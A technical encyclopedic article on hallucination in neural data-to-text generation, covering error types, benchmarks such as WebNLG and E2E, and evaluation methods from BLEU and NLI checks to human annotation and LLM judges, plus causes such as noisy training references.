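# Hallucination in neural data-to-text generation

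## The task and the kinds of error

Data-to-text generation is the task of writing prose that states the content of structured data, such as a table of match statistics, weather readings or facts from a database. Engineers built the first systems from hand-written rules, and some commercial systems still work that way. Since about 2015 researchers have mostly used neural networks, which learn the task from examples of data paired with text. Neural systems tend to write more fluently, but they sometimes state things that the data does not support, and researchers call this hallucination. Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024), in *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, had annotators mark the content errors in 30 texts from each of 15 systems. The three rule-based systems averaged 32 errors, the ten neural systems trained for the task averaged 43, and two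 large language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (both long superseded), averaged 48.

How much an error matters depends on the use. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, point to medicine, where a false summary of a patient's record could endanger the patient. Thomson and colleagues, in a paper on evaluating factual accuracy, warn that even rare errors can make people lose trust in a system and stop using it.

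Researchers have tried to reduce the errors by changing the system's design. A system can write the whole text at once, or it can first order and group the facts and then put them into words. A line of experiments that began in 2019 tested whether the extra steps make errors rarer.

### Triples and benchmarks

Many of those experiments use a simple kind of data, the triple, which is one fact written as subject, predicate and object. (Italy; capital; Rome) is a triple, and it means that the capital of Italy is Rome. The format belongs to the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a web standard, and DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, uses it. Kasner and Dušek (2022), in *Neural Pipeline for Zero-Shot Data-to-Text Generation*, define the task over such facts. The input is a set X = {x₁, …, xₙ}, where each xᵢ consists of a subject sᵢ, a predicate pᵢ and an object oᵢ, and the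 output is a description Y in natural language. One of their inputs concerns a small airport in the United States:

- (Andrews County Airport; location; Texas)
- (Andrews County Airport; runwayLength; 896.0)
- (Andrews County Airport; elevationAboveTheSeaLevel (in metres); 973.0)

The set of facts has no meaningful order and does not indicate which facts belong in the same sentence. The predicates are terse labels, so a writer must already know, for example, that the runway length is in metres.

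The airport example comes from WebNLG, a benchmark that pairs small sets of DBpedia triples with descriptions by crowd workers. *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task* (Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues, 2020) describes version 3.0, which contains about 16,700 English triple sets and 45,000 texts, or around three reference texts (human-written descriptions used for training or scoring) per set. Each set holds one to seven triples. The training data covers 16 subject categories, including airports, astronauts, food and politicians. Half of the test sets, 896 of 1,779, come from three categories that are not in the training data: films, scientists and musical works. These unseen domains test whether a system has learned to describe facts in general or only the facts it saw in training.

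The triples in each WebNLG input share entities, so they form a connected graph, according to the data card from GEM, a collection of text-generation benchmarks. In the airport example, all three triples have the same subject. In other inputs, the object of one triple is the subject of the next, as in (Alfa Romeo 164; assembly; Italy) and (Italy; capital; Rome).

The E2E dataset, named for the end-to-end learning it was meant to support, covers only restaurants and has 50,602 pairs of input and text (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2017, *The E2E Dataset*). Each input lists at least three of eight attributes: name, type of establishment, food, price range, customer rating, area, a nearby landmark and whether the restaurant suits families. Crowd workers wrote the texts from pictures of the attributes, since earlier work had shown that pictures elicit more natural prose, and they could skip attributes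 that seemed unimportant. The texts often don't match their inputs exactly. For a French restaurant called Loch Fyne, family-friendly and charging less than £20, one worker wrote "a family-friendly restaurant providing wine and cheese at a low cost", which drops the French food and adds wine and cheese. Novikova and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 pairs and found that 22% of the texts left something out and 18% added something.

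Restaurant attributes convert easily into triples. Kasner and Dušek make the restaurant's name the subject, which gives triples such as (Loch Fyne; food; French). Every fact then has the same subject, so the chains found in WebNLG cannot occur.

### One-stage systems and pipelines

A one-stage system takes all the data and writes the whole text in a single step. It is end-to-end if it learns to do this directly from pairs of data and text. End-to-end systems are appealing largely for practical reasons, since nobody has to annotate which words in a training text express which fact or write new rules for each domain. A large language model given triples and an instruction also works in one stage, even without task-specific training. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models this way. Their English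 prompt contains the triples and an instruction to write one fluent sentence, or two short ones, expressing every fact and adding none.

A pipeline splits the work into stages, each of which passes its output to the next. It typically orders the facts and groups them into sentences before writing the final wording. The stages can be rules, neural networks or a mixture, and a person can inspect the intermediate results. Pipelines dominated the field before end-to-end learning. For the airport, Kasner and Dušek's pipeline put the location first, in its own sentence, then combined the runway length and the elevation in a second sentence.

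### The errors, on one example

Kasner and Dušek built versions of their system with one, two and three stages, and trained each version on two variants of a corpus. All six systems wrote the same two sentences about the airport. The first is "Andrews County Airport is located in Andrews County, Texas," and the second describes the runway as "896.0 m long and 973.0 metres above the sea level." Kasner and Dušek present this as correct behaviour. The faulty sentences below are invented examples, one for each kind of error.

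Hallucination is generated text that the input data does not support. Ji and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Intrinsic hallucination contradicts the data, while extrinsic hallucination adds information that the data neither supports nor contradicts. In an invented example, the data places Andrews County Airport in Texas, with a runway length of 896.0 m and an elevation of 973.0 metres above sea level. Giving the elevation as 793.0 metres would be an intrinsic hallucination, and describing the airport as a general aviation airport would be an extrinsic one. In Ji and colleagues' example, a basketball report, the data gave the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses. A text that put their record at 18–4 contradicted the data, and a remark that Houston had won two straight games went beyond it.

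Content that goes beyond the data may still be true. Andrews County Airport, for example, is a general aviation airport, meaning that it serves private and other non-airline flights. A text can also follow the data closely and be wrong about the world. The airport has three runways, the longest 1,773 metres, and its official elevation is 967 metres, but a description with those figures would count as a hallucination against the triples. Ji and colleagues therefore distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. Data-to-text researchers care mainly about faithfulness. Kochelka and colleagues deliberately gave their models some false data, including a triple that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year, which counted as an error because it contradicted the data.

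Current work still distinguishes between contradicting the input and going beyond it, but under other names. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) has separate labels for incorrect facts and for claims that cannot be checked against the input, as well as labels for misleading content and other errors. On facts from Wikidata, the model Qwen3-32B, prompted without further training, made about 28 uncheckable claims and 11 incorrect ones per 100 texts, as counted by an LLM judge (a large language model that scores another model's output). After training on WebNLG, it made 3 uncheckable claims and 17 incorrect ones. A single figure for hallucination would have fallen by about half and hidden the rise in incorrect claims.

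An omission is an input fact that the text leaves out. The invented sentence "Andrews County Airport is located in Texas, 973.0 metres above sea level" is true to the data but omits the runway. Huidrom and colleagues use the term addition for content that has no counterpart in the input. Under their test, adding something to the text repairs an omission, while removing something repairs an addition. Repetition, which Kasner and Dušek count as redundancy, states the same fact twice when the input has it once. It reads badly but does not mislead, as in the invented sentence "Andrews County Airport, in Texas, has an 896.0 m runway, is 973.0 metres above sea level and is located in Texas."

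Incorrect fact merging is harder to spot. The system combines separate true facts into a sentence that asserts a relation the data does not contain, as in this other invented example: "Andrews County Airport has an 896.0 m runway and is located in Texas, which lies 973.0 metres above sea level." Every name and number comes from the input, and none is missing, but the sentence gives the airport's elevation as that of Texas. Good writers often put several facts into one sentence, and the instructions that Kochelka and colleagues wrote for their LLM judges accept this as long as every claim traces back to its own triple.

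Strictly speaking, a merged claim is also a hallucination, because the data does not support it. But Kasner and Dušek count it separately, and I think the definitions of Huidrom and colleagues show why this makes sense.

Deleting words would lose the elevation, inserting words would leave the false claim in place, and only rewording repairs the sentence. Under those definitions, the error is strictly neither an omission nor an addition, since both exclude words that misstate an input fact. The scheme of Kochelka and colleagues fits the error more closely because it has a category for outputs that mention the right entities but connect them by the wrong relation.

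Huidrom and colleagues avoid the word "hallucination" because in psychology it means a perception without an external stimulus, and they speak of "additions" instead. The organisers of the 2023 WebNLG contest also used "additions". According to *XQDT* (2026), their human evaluation covered omissions, additions, repetitions and fluency. Others keep the word and grade hallucinations by severity. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) treats a typo in a name as a minor hallucination and an unsupported fact as a major one.

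The word "hallucination" often means something else outside data-to-text generation. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it only for a confident incorrect response, and reports that only 35% of recent hallucination papers define it that way. Under the instructions for open-domain question answering in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), correct details absent from the reference answer are not hallucinations. That rule would allow the remark about general aviation, which a data-to-text evaluation would reject.

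### Disputed boundaries

The airport text that Kasner and Dušek present as correct is open to dispute. It places the airport in "Andrews County, Texas", but the location triple gives only Texas. The county is a correct guess from the airport's name, which is also in the input, but airports are not always in the place they are named after. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, the claim is an extrinsic hallucination even though it is true. Kochelka and colleagues have a label for over-specific claims, which they count as hallucination.

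The elevation raises a different problem. In the data, 973.0 metres is the airport's elevation, but the text presents it as the runway's, which fits the definition of incorrect fact merging. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Airport elevation* defines the term as the height of the highest point on any of the airport's runways, and lists "runway elevation" as a synonym. The sentence is therefore defensible, but only to a reader who knows that definition, because the triples do not contain it. The same construction would be wrong with other facts. If the input had included the airport's area, a system writing this way could have assigned that area to the runway, as in (again an invented sentence) "Its runway is 896.0 m long and covers 105 hectares."

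The units are also open to dispute. The runway triple contains a number with no unit, and the "m" in the output comes from a sentence pattern that Kasner and Dušek wrote by hand for that predicate. The human reference text correctly attaches the location and the elevation to the airport, but it gives 973.0 and 896 without units, although the data specifies metres for the elevation.

How many errors an evaluation finds therefore depends on how much inference it allows. Kochelka and colleagues' prompt forbids a model to infer anything beyond what the triples literally state. One triple gave Ľubomír Lisý's field as neurology, and Gemma 4 31B wrote that he is a neurologist. The LLM judge DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview marked this as an incorrect relation because a person can work in neurology without being a neurologist. Yet the judges' instructions accept "is located in" for the predicate "country",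 which is also a small inference. An annotator as strict as DeepSeek was about the neurologist would probably find two errors in the airport text, the county and the runway's elevation, where Kasner and Dušek found none.

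## How the errors are counted

Comparisons of pipelines with one-stage systems depend on error counts, which vary with the counting method. The most direct method is to have people read the outputs and mark the errors, but researchers seldom do this. In *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) reviewed the papers of three text-generation conferences from 2010, 2015 and 2020. Of the 71 papers with a text-generation system as a main contribution, five sorted the system's errors into categories and reported how common each was, while more than half did not mention any errors.

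### Word overlap

Papers more often report automatic scores. The best known, BLEU, comes from machine translation. It compares an output with one or more reference texts and calculates what share of the output's words also occur in a reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It combines the four shares into one score, which most papers report on a scale from 0 to 100, and lowers the score for outputs that are too short. BLEU does not use the input data.

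BLEU cannot measure faithfulness because it scores a text by the words and word sequences it shares with a reference. Suppose the triple is (Italy; capital; Rome) and the reference is "The capital of Italy is Rome." The false sentence "The capital of Italy is Milan" shares five of its six words and four of its five word pairs with the reference. The true sentence "Italy has Rome as its capital" scores far lower because it shares only three of its six words and no word pairs.

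The references contain errors too. Many of the restaurant descriptions add or drop attributes, and professional writers also make mistakes. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, had annotators check 40 human-written basketball reports from a standard dataset. They found 63 errors, not counting statements they could not check. One writer had swapped the digits of a player's minutes on court, giving 43 instead of 34.

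BLEU tracks human judgement to some extent. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, cite a correlation of 0.59 between BLEU and human ratings of WebNLG outputs. But they found that raters who were supposed to judge accuracy gave lower marks to accurate texts in clumsy English, so part of that correlation may come from fluency.

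*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026) uses ToTTo, a benchmark that asks for a description of highlighted cells in a Wikipedia table. Its main model, LLaDA, is a diffusion language model, which fills in a masked sequence over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The study gives each set of outputs a BLEU score, which measures closeness to the reference descriptions, and an entailment score between 0 and 1 from a model that judges whether the description follows from the table.

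With no worked examples in the prompt, LLaDA scored 11.3 on BLEU and 0.78 on entailment. One example raised BLEU to 21.5 and lowered entailment to 0.63, and five examples gave scores of 22.0 and 0.52. The best BLEU score in the study, 24.2, came from a version of LLaDA that the researchers had fine-tuned on ToTTo, and its entailment was only 0.36. Someone choosing a system by BLEU would have picked one of the least faithful settings of the model.

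Merimi and colleagues also sorted 30 outputs per model by hand, all from prompts with three examples. They judged 47% of the original model's outputs faithful, against 27% for the version with further training. The further-trained version more often put a wrong name into an otherwise sensible sentence. They suggest the extra training taught the model the expected format without removing errors of this kind. The check is small, and it used only one prompt length, so it does not cover the fall from 0.78 to 0.52. The models are also small by current standards, but the argument against BLEU doesn't depend on these numbers, because it follows from how the score works.

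### Checking with natural language inference

The entailment score in that study relies on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). An NLI model estimates the probabilities that the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Dušek and Kasner built a check for data-to-text generation that needs no reference texts, using an NLI model that other researchers had trained on general English.

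It begins by turning each triple into a sentence with a template, because an NLI model reads text and not data. Each predicate has its own template, such as "<subject> is located in <object>". Where none exists, a general one fills the gap: "The <predicate> of <subject> is <object>." Call the resulting sentences f₁, …, fₙ and the generated text Y. The text passes if

- Y entails fᵢ, for every i from 1 to n, and
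- f₁, …, fₙ together entail Y.

For the first condition, the model takes the whole text as the premise and tests each fact separately as the hypothesis, counting each failure as an omission. For the second, the premise is all the facts together and the hypothesis is the text, and a failure counts as hallucination. A test passes when entailment is the most probable of the three answers.

In Dušek and Kasner's example, the data describes a restaurant called Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gives "Blue Spice is located in the riverside" a 0.97 probability of following from the text, but gives "Blue Spice is a pub" only 0.04, so the check records an omission. The text has a 0.11 probability of following from the facts, because they include nothing about children, so the check also records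 a hallucination.

On 2,230 WebNLG outputs, the check agreed with crowd workers' ratings in more than 75% of cases. Dušek and Kasner then read 100 of the disagreements and decided that the check was right in 42 and the crowd in 51. In the rest, both were wrong or the case was unclear. Some false alarms came from the templates. For the novel *Aenir*, the template sentence was "One of the languages of Aenir is English language", and the check rejected the correct text "aenir is written in english". Huidrom, Dušek and colleagues (2022), in *Two Reproductions of a Human-Assessed Comparative Evaluation of a Semantic Error Detection System*, report two repeats of this human evaluation, one with the original evaluators and one with new ones. How closely the results matched depended on the data and the labelling task.

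### How a merged fact can pass

Incorrect fact merging is a harder case for the check. In one example from Kasner and Dušek's pipeline experiments, the input has two triples, (Akron, Ohio; country; United States) and (United States; language; English language). The templates turn them into "Akron, Ohio is from United States" and "English language is spoken in United States". The two-stage systems wrote "Akron, Ohio is from United States. English language is spoken in Akron, Ohio." Kasner and Dušek class this as an error because the data gives a language only for the country.

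The omission tests come first, and both facts pass. The text contains the sentence about Akron's country word for word. The fact about English follows from the text, because if people speak English in Akron, and Akron is in the United States, then people speak English in the United States.

The hallucination test checks whether the two facts entail the text. The text's first sentence repeats a fact. The second does not strictly follow, because a language spoken in a country need not be the language of every city there. Romansh is spoken in Switzerland, for example, but Geneva is a French-speaking city. A strict reader would answer "neutral", and the check would report a hallucination. But NLI models are trained on people's judgements about what one sentence implies about another, and most people would accept that residents of Akron speak English. If the model predicts entailment, the check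 labels the whole text correct. Kasner and Dušek do not report the result for this output.

A merge of this type leaves every input fact recoverable, so the omission tests don't detect an error. The result then depends on one yes-or-no answer about the whole text, and plausible false relations are the most likely to get a yes.

The published figures suggest that the NLI check often misses incorrect merges. For the two three-stage versions of Kasner and Dušek's pipeline, the check reported hallucination in 7% and 15% of the WebNLG outputs. When Kasner and Dušek examined 100 outputs from each version themselves, they counted 37 and 39 incorrect merges. The figures are not strictly comparable, since one text can contain several incorrect merges and the omission tests may have caught some of them. Even so, the NLI score alone would have made these systems look much more faithful than they were.

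### Hand-written patterns

For the E2E restaurant dataset, researchers also use the slot-error script, a set of regular expressions (patterns for finding strings of text) that match the usual ways of expressing each attribute value. The script reports an attribute as missing if it finds no match, and as added if it finds a value that the input lacks. This method is practical only because the dataset has just eight attributes.

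The script correctly judged 99.5% of 400 expert-labelled outputs from one neural system, compared with 97.8% for the NLI check. On 200 human-written texts, the script's accuracy was only 82%, because people vary their wording more, and the NLI check's was 60%. The script does not recognise "for all the family" as meaning that a restaurant is family-friendly, and it ignores additions outside the eight attributes, such as "with full service".

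High accuracy on one system's outputs does not carry over to another's. When Kasner and Dušek ran the script on their pipelines, it reported added facts in 7% of the outputs of one three-stage version. The NLI check found hallucination in 0.1%, and they found none in the 100 outputs they read. Most of the reported errors they examined were false alarms. In the phrase "price range and high customer rating", for example, "high" describes the rating, but the script matched it to "price range" and recorded a high price range that was not in the input. Their models tend to repeat phrases, so one faulty pattern can produce the same false alarm many times. The script did catch some real errors, including a customer rating of "3 out of 4" that should have been 3 out of 5.

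### Human annotation

*A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) presents a protocol for longer texts, basketball reports of about 300 words that neural systems wrote from match statistics. Annotators mark each wrong word or phrase and assign it to one of six categories: a wrong number, a wrong name, some other wrong word, a context error, a statement they cannot check, or anything else. A context error is a phrase that misleads because of the text around it. In one example, a report on a game between the Memphis Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns names the Grizzlies' leading scorer and continues with "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the Suns. This is the category closest to incorrect fact merging.

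Finding the errors takes patience and knowledge of basketball. Of 18 crowd workers who attempted the qualifying exercise, ten made no effort and four failed to find the required 70% of known errors. Three of the remaining four annotated all the reports, and the researchers combined their annotations by majority vote. This gave 418 errors in 21 reports, about 20 per report. Of these, 184 were wrong numbers and 19 were context errors. Each report cost about $30 and took half an hour of a researcher's time.

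Annotators compare the report with the real game, not the system's input. If the data records only that Memphis played at home and the report places the game in Memphis, the claim counts as an error only if the teams played elsewhere. Thomson and Reiter think this is closer to what readers want. Their totals therefore measure factuality rather than faithfulness, which is what the triple benchmarks measure.

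Even careful annotators can count the same mistake differently. Suppose a report gives Lou Williams 30 points and 6 rebounds, but those figures belong to Solomon Hill. An annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Under the protocol, annotators should choose the marking with the fewest errors, but finding it in a badly garbled sentence takes effort, and they do not always choose the same one.

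Agreement is nevertheless high. Thomson and colleagues applied the protocol to 90 reports and had four people verify the results. Each annotator had found between 82% and 87% of the verified errors, and any two together had found at least 96%. Between 92% and 98% of the errors each annotator had marked were real. These figures slightly overstate the annotators' accuracy, because three of the four verifiers had done the original annotation, and an error that everybody missed could not appear on the list. In a separate test that avoids this problem, the researchers planted 355 simple errors in human-written reports, and at least two of three annotators found 94% of them. Thomson and Reiter, in *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study*, report that the average number of errors was consistent across three rounds of annotation, although the figures for single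 systems and error types varied more.

Kasner and Dušek's hand counts followed a much less rigorous procedure. *ReproHum #1018-09* (Klubička and Kelleher, 2024) reports that the two annotated the outputs themselves, without written guidelines or definitions of the errors, and that no text had two readers. Klubička and Kelleher had two new annotators recount the redundancies in the 600 restaurant texts. The one-stage systems again had far more than the others, but the new totals were about twice as high, 156 against 79 for one system and 84 against 41 for the other. The new annotators had worked out their own rules, and one of them counted "fast food food" as a repetition. Klubička and Kelleher did not repeat the merge counts, which come from the same original annotation. It seems safer to trust those counts for large differences between systems than for exact rates.

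Researchers can also use good annotations to test automatic methods. Thomson and colleagues invited other researchers to build error detectors for the basketball reports. The best fully automatic one found 69% of the errors, and 76% of the errors it flagged were real. It found no context errors.

### LLM judges

Many recent evaluations use an LLM judge instead. Kochelka and colleagues gave each judge the triples, the generated text and a long list of rules, and asked for a faithfulness score from 1 to 5 and a list of the incorrect claims. To check the scores, they labelled 540 outputs themselves and compared five judges with those labels.

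Kochelka and colleagues measured agreement between the judge's scores and the human ones with weighted kappa. This is the average squared difference between the two sets of scores, divided by the average squared difference expected by chance, with the result subtracted from 1. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. They later labelled another 108 outputs, which they had kept out of the tuning.

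| Judge | Kappa, 540 outputs | Same score as the human | Kappa, 108 held-out outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (low reasoning effort) | 0.776 | 67.6% | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 0.744 | 66.7% | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 65.7% | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (low) | 0.700 | 65.4% | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 54.8% | 0.350 |

Kochelka and colleagues revised the judge's instructions on the 540 outputs until DeepSeek's scores came closer to their own, and they attribute DeepSeek's drop on the held-out outputs to overfitting. They used Kimi K3 as their main judge because Claude Opus 5 would have cost too much on more than 100,000 outputs.

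Each output has only one human label, so it is unknown how often two annotators would agree, or how close a kappa of 0.776 is to that level of agreement. A quarter of the outputs are in Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany. None of the annotators speaks it, although they know the related Czech and Slovak.

Judges agree much more on averages than on single texts. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, the scores of two judges correlated at 0.67 on individual outputs and at 0.96 on whole systems. Averaging reduces random disagreement, which makes judges useful for ranking systems, but it does not remove a judge's consistent tendencies. On the English outputs in Kochelka and colleagues' study, DeepSeek reported hallucination in about 11% of the texts and Kimi K3 in about 3%, while Kimi K3 reported several times as many omissions.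 Whether a study described these systems as prone to adding facts or to leaving them out would therefore depend on which judge it used.

Such habits can also create an apparent finding. To test whether models write less faithfully when the input data is false, Kochelka and colleagues compared the scores for matching true and false inputs. With Kimi K3 as the judge, the difference was −0.049 points on the five-point scale. With DeepSeek scoring the same outputs, it was −0.177, more than three times as large. On its own, DeepSeek's figure would have looked like clear evidence that false data makes models less faithful.

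Kimi K3's smaller figure is uncertain too. On the outputs with human labels, its scores were higher than the annotators' by 0.35 points when the data was true, but by only 0.16 points when it was false. This 0.19-point bias towards true data is about four times the effect that appeared in its scores. The bias may be smaller on the other outputs, because the labelled ones include a larger share of poor texts.

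## Why a one-stage model adds facts

The unsupported statements that these methods count have more than one cause, and the most basic lies in how a neural system learns to write. Engineers train a one-stage model on pairs of data x and reference text y. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and gives each token a probability that depends on the data and on the tokens so far. The probability of the whole text is the product of these:

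P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Training minimises the loss −log P(y | x), summed over all pairs of input data x and reference text y, to make the reference texts as probable as possible given their data. The loss does not measure whether the data supports the reference. If a reference includes an unsupported remark, the model can lower its loss by making that remark more probable, just as it can with a supported fact.

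Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 training pairs describe similar restaurants and that none of the inputs mentions children. In 80 pairs the writer stopped after the last fact. In the other 20 the writer added that the restaurant welcomes children. Call q the probability that the model gives to adding the remark. The part of the loss that depends on this choice is

L(q) = −20 ln q − 80 ln(1 − q)

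The derivative of the loss, −20/q + 80/(1 − q), equals zero at q = 0.2, so the best-fitting model adds the remark a fifth of the time. Its loss is about 50. A more faithful model, which adds the remark one time in a hundred, has a loss of about 93, and a model that gives the remark zero probability has an infinite loss.

How often the remark appears in the generated texts also depends on decoding, the procedure that turns probabilities into words. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so it would add the remark to about a fifth of the texts. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would never add this remark. If 60 of the 100 writers had added it in the same words, greedy decoding would add it every time.

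Kasner and Dušek give an example from the E2E restaurant dataset. The input describes Wildwood as a French restaurant by the riverside, near Raja Indian Cuisine. The human writer called it "amazing" and ended with "They love kids", although the input contains nothing about children. The pair comes from a cleaned version of the dataset, in which a script had edited the inputs to match the texts. The original input may have marked Wildwood as family-friendly, and the script may have deleted that attribute because it did not recognise the phrase. Either way, a model trained on this pair learns to mention children when the input does not.

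Texts that people wrote for some other purpose diverge from the data much more often. WikiBio, another benchmark, pairs 728,321 Wikipedia infoboxes with the first sentences of their articles, and about 62% of those sentences contain information that the infobox lacks. *Sticking to the Facts* (Tian, Narayan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Frank Lino. His infobox has a birth date, a birthplace and the caption "FBI surveillance photo", but the article's first sentence identifies him as a captain in the Bonanno crime family who became an informant. A model can't work that out from the infobox, so to fit pairs like this one it has to learn to guess people's occupations.

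Researchers have tested whether cleaner references reduce the errors. They have also tested whether the decoder relies too much on familiar word patterns and whether the model draws on facts from pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of general text.

### Noisy references

Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, cleaned the E2E restaurant dataset by automatically changing the inputs to match the texts. The slot-error script identified the attribute values in each text, and these became the new input. For example, one input placed a coffee shop named Cotto by the riverside and gave a price range, but the writer put it in the city centre and left out its prices. The cleaned input gives the area as the city centre and has no price range. A hand check of 200 cleaned pairs found script mistakes in 39.

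They trained TGen, a small neural system from 2016, on both versions of the data. TGen produces several candidate texts, and a second model, the reranker, picks the one that seems to match the input best. The table gives the errors on the original test inputs as percentages of all attributes.

| System | Training data | Added | Missing | Wrong value | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGen without reranker | Original | 0.06 | 15.77 | 0.11 | 15.94 |
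| TGen without reranker | Cleaned | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| TGen with reranker | Original | 0.14 | 4.11 | 0.03 | 4.27 |
| TGen with reranker | Only additions corrected | 0.04 | 3.04 | 0.00 | 3.09 |
| TGen with reranker | Only omissions corrected | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| TGen with reranker | Cleaned | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Cleaning the data cut the error rate of TGen with its reranker from 4.27% to 0.12%. Clean data alone reduced TGen's errors more than the reranker alone, and BLEU hardly changed. The error rate of a second system, SC-LSTM, fell only from 31.5% to 29.4%, and Dušek and colleagues suspect that it could not handle the dataset in the first place.

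Almost all the errors that disappeared after the cleaning were omissions. Additions were rare both before and after it, though they became slightly more common in the system without the reranker. With the reranker, most of the few remaining errors were additions. In a manual check of 100 outputs, the system trained on the original data left out 22 attributes, the one trained on cleaned data left out none, and neither added any. The experiment is therefore good evidence that noisy references cause errors, but it provides little evidence about hallucination.

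TGen added little, although Novikova and colleagues had found additions in 18% of a sample of the dataset's texts. Decoding probably explains part of this, since a system that looks for the most probable text will tend to leave out a remark that only a minority of writers made. The script would also miss an addition like "amazing". Dušek and colleagues point out that the test inputs are longer than the training inputs, with 6.91 attributes on average against 5.52. This may explain the omissions, since a model that has learned to mention five or six attributes may stop too early.

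Cleaning also made the training data more varied, because correcting the inputs raised the number of distinct ones from 4,862 to 8,362. Dušek and colleagues attribute the improvement to more accurate training data because it also appeared on a cleaned and equally varied test set, where the error rate fell from 4.05% to 0.87%. But the cleaned training set was also the more varied one in that comparison, so the test does not separate the effect of accuracy from that of variety. They left that for future work.

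The WikiBio dataset allows a more direct test of additions. In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021) labelled every word of WikiBio's reference texts as supported or unsupported. A noun, adjective or number counts as supported if it appears in the infobox, or if it often occurs alongside the same infobox entries elsewhere in the dataset. All the words in a statement get the same label, based on their average score. These labels matched human labels for 87.5% of words.

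By this measure, 23.8% of the words in the references are unsupported. A standard model trained on these references produced only 4.2% unsupported words, as one would expect from decoding that favours the most probable text. When Rebuffel and colleagues deleted the unsupported words from the references and trained the same model on the result, its rate fell to 0.74%. This figure may make the method look better than it is, because the same labels served for both filtering and scoring. However, human raters also judged 86% of the sentences from the model trained on filtered references to be fully factual, compared with 32% of the human references and 55% of the sentences from a different model, which was trained on unfiltered references and had the best BLEU score.

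But the filtered model wrote shorter and clumsier sentences. For Wayne R. Dynes, whose infobox gives a birth date and describes him as a professor, historian and encyclopedist, it wrote only that he "is a professor". It had learned to write fragments from references with words deleted. Filtering out whole examples avoids this problem but leaves less training data. Kasner and Dušek discarded about a quarter of their pipeline's training corpus this way.

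These models are now outdated, but references still shape what newer ones add. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, still lists references that go beyond their source as one cause of hallucination, with summarisation as its example. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* gives more direct evidence. In its experiments, Qwen3-32B made far fewer uncheckable claims but more incorrect ones after training on WebNLG, whose references mostly keep to the triples. Clean references seem to teach a large model not to add things, without teaching it to restate the data correctly. Merimi and colleagues saw faithfulness fall after training on ToTTo, even though annotators had removed unsupported content from its references.

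### Fluent habit

When a model chooses the next word, it can draw on the data and on the words it has already written. Often the previous words alone suggest a fluent continuation. A standard model tested by Tian and colleagues described Frank Lino as "an American criminal defense attorney", which is natural English and loosely related to the FBI caption in the data, but false. They conjecture that such errors arise when the decoder produces an informative word without attending to the data, and they built a score to detect such words.

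In their network, the vector that determines the next word is the sum of a part a, which comes from the data, and a part h, which comes from the preceding words. An attention score A measures how much the data contributes:

A = ‖a‖ / ½(‖a‖ + ‖h‖ + ‖a + h‖)

It lies between 0 and 1. A separate language model, which sees little of the data, supplies a second quantity, P_B, the probability of the word as part of a stock sentence pattern. The confidence score for the word is

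C = A + (1 − A) × P_B

The numbers in this example are invented but typical. "Brooklyn", which the model copies from the infobox, might have A = 0.9 and P_B = 0.01, so its confidence C is about 0.90. The word "born" needs no support from the data, and with A = 0.3 and P_B = 0.9, its confidence is 0.93. For "attorney", with A = 0.3 and P_B = 0.01, confidence is only 0.31.

Tian and colleagues used the score in both training and generation. In training, the model mostly skipped reference words with low confidence. In generation, they multiplied each candidate word's probability by a power of its confidence, so unsupported words became less likely. On 500 WikiBio examples, human raters found 86.8% of the resulting sentences faithful, against 79.6% for the same network without these changes. The sentences were about two words shorter and covered slightly less of the infobox. For Frank Lino, the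 new model wrote only that he "is an American". The raters accepted a statement if either the infobox or the reference supported it, so a guess at an occupation would have passed if it matched the reference, and both percentages are probably too high.

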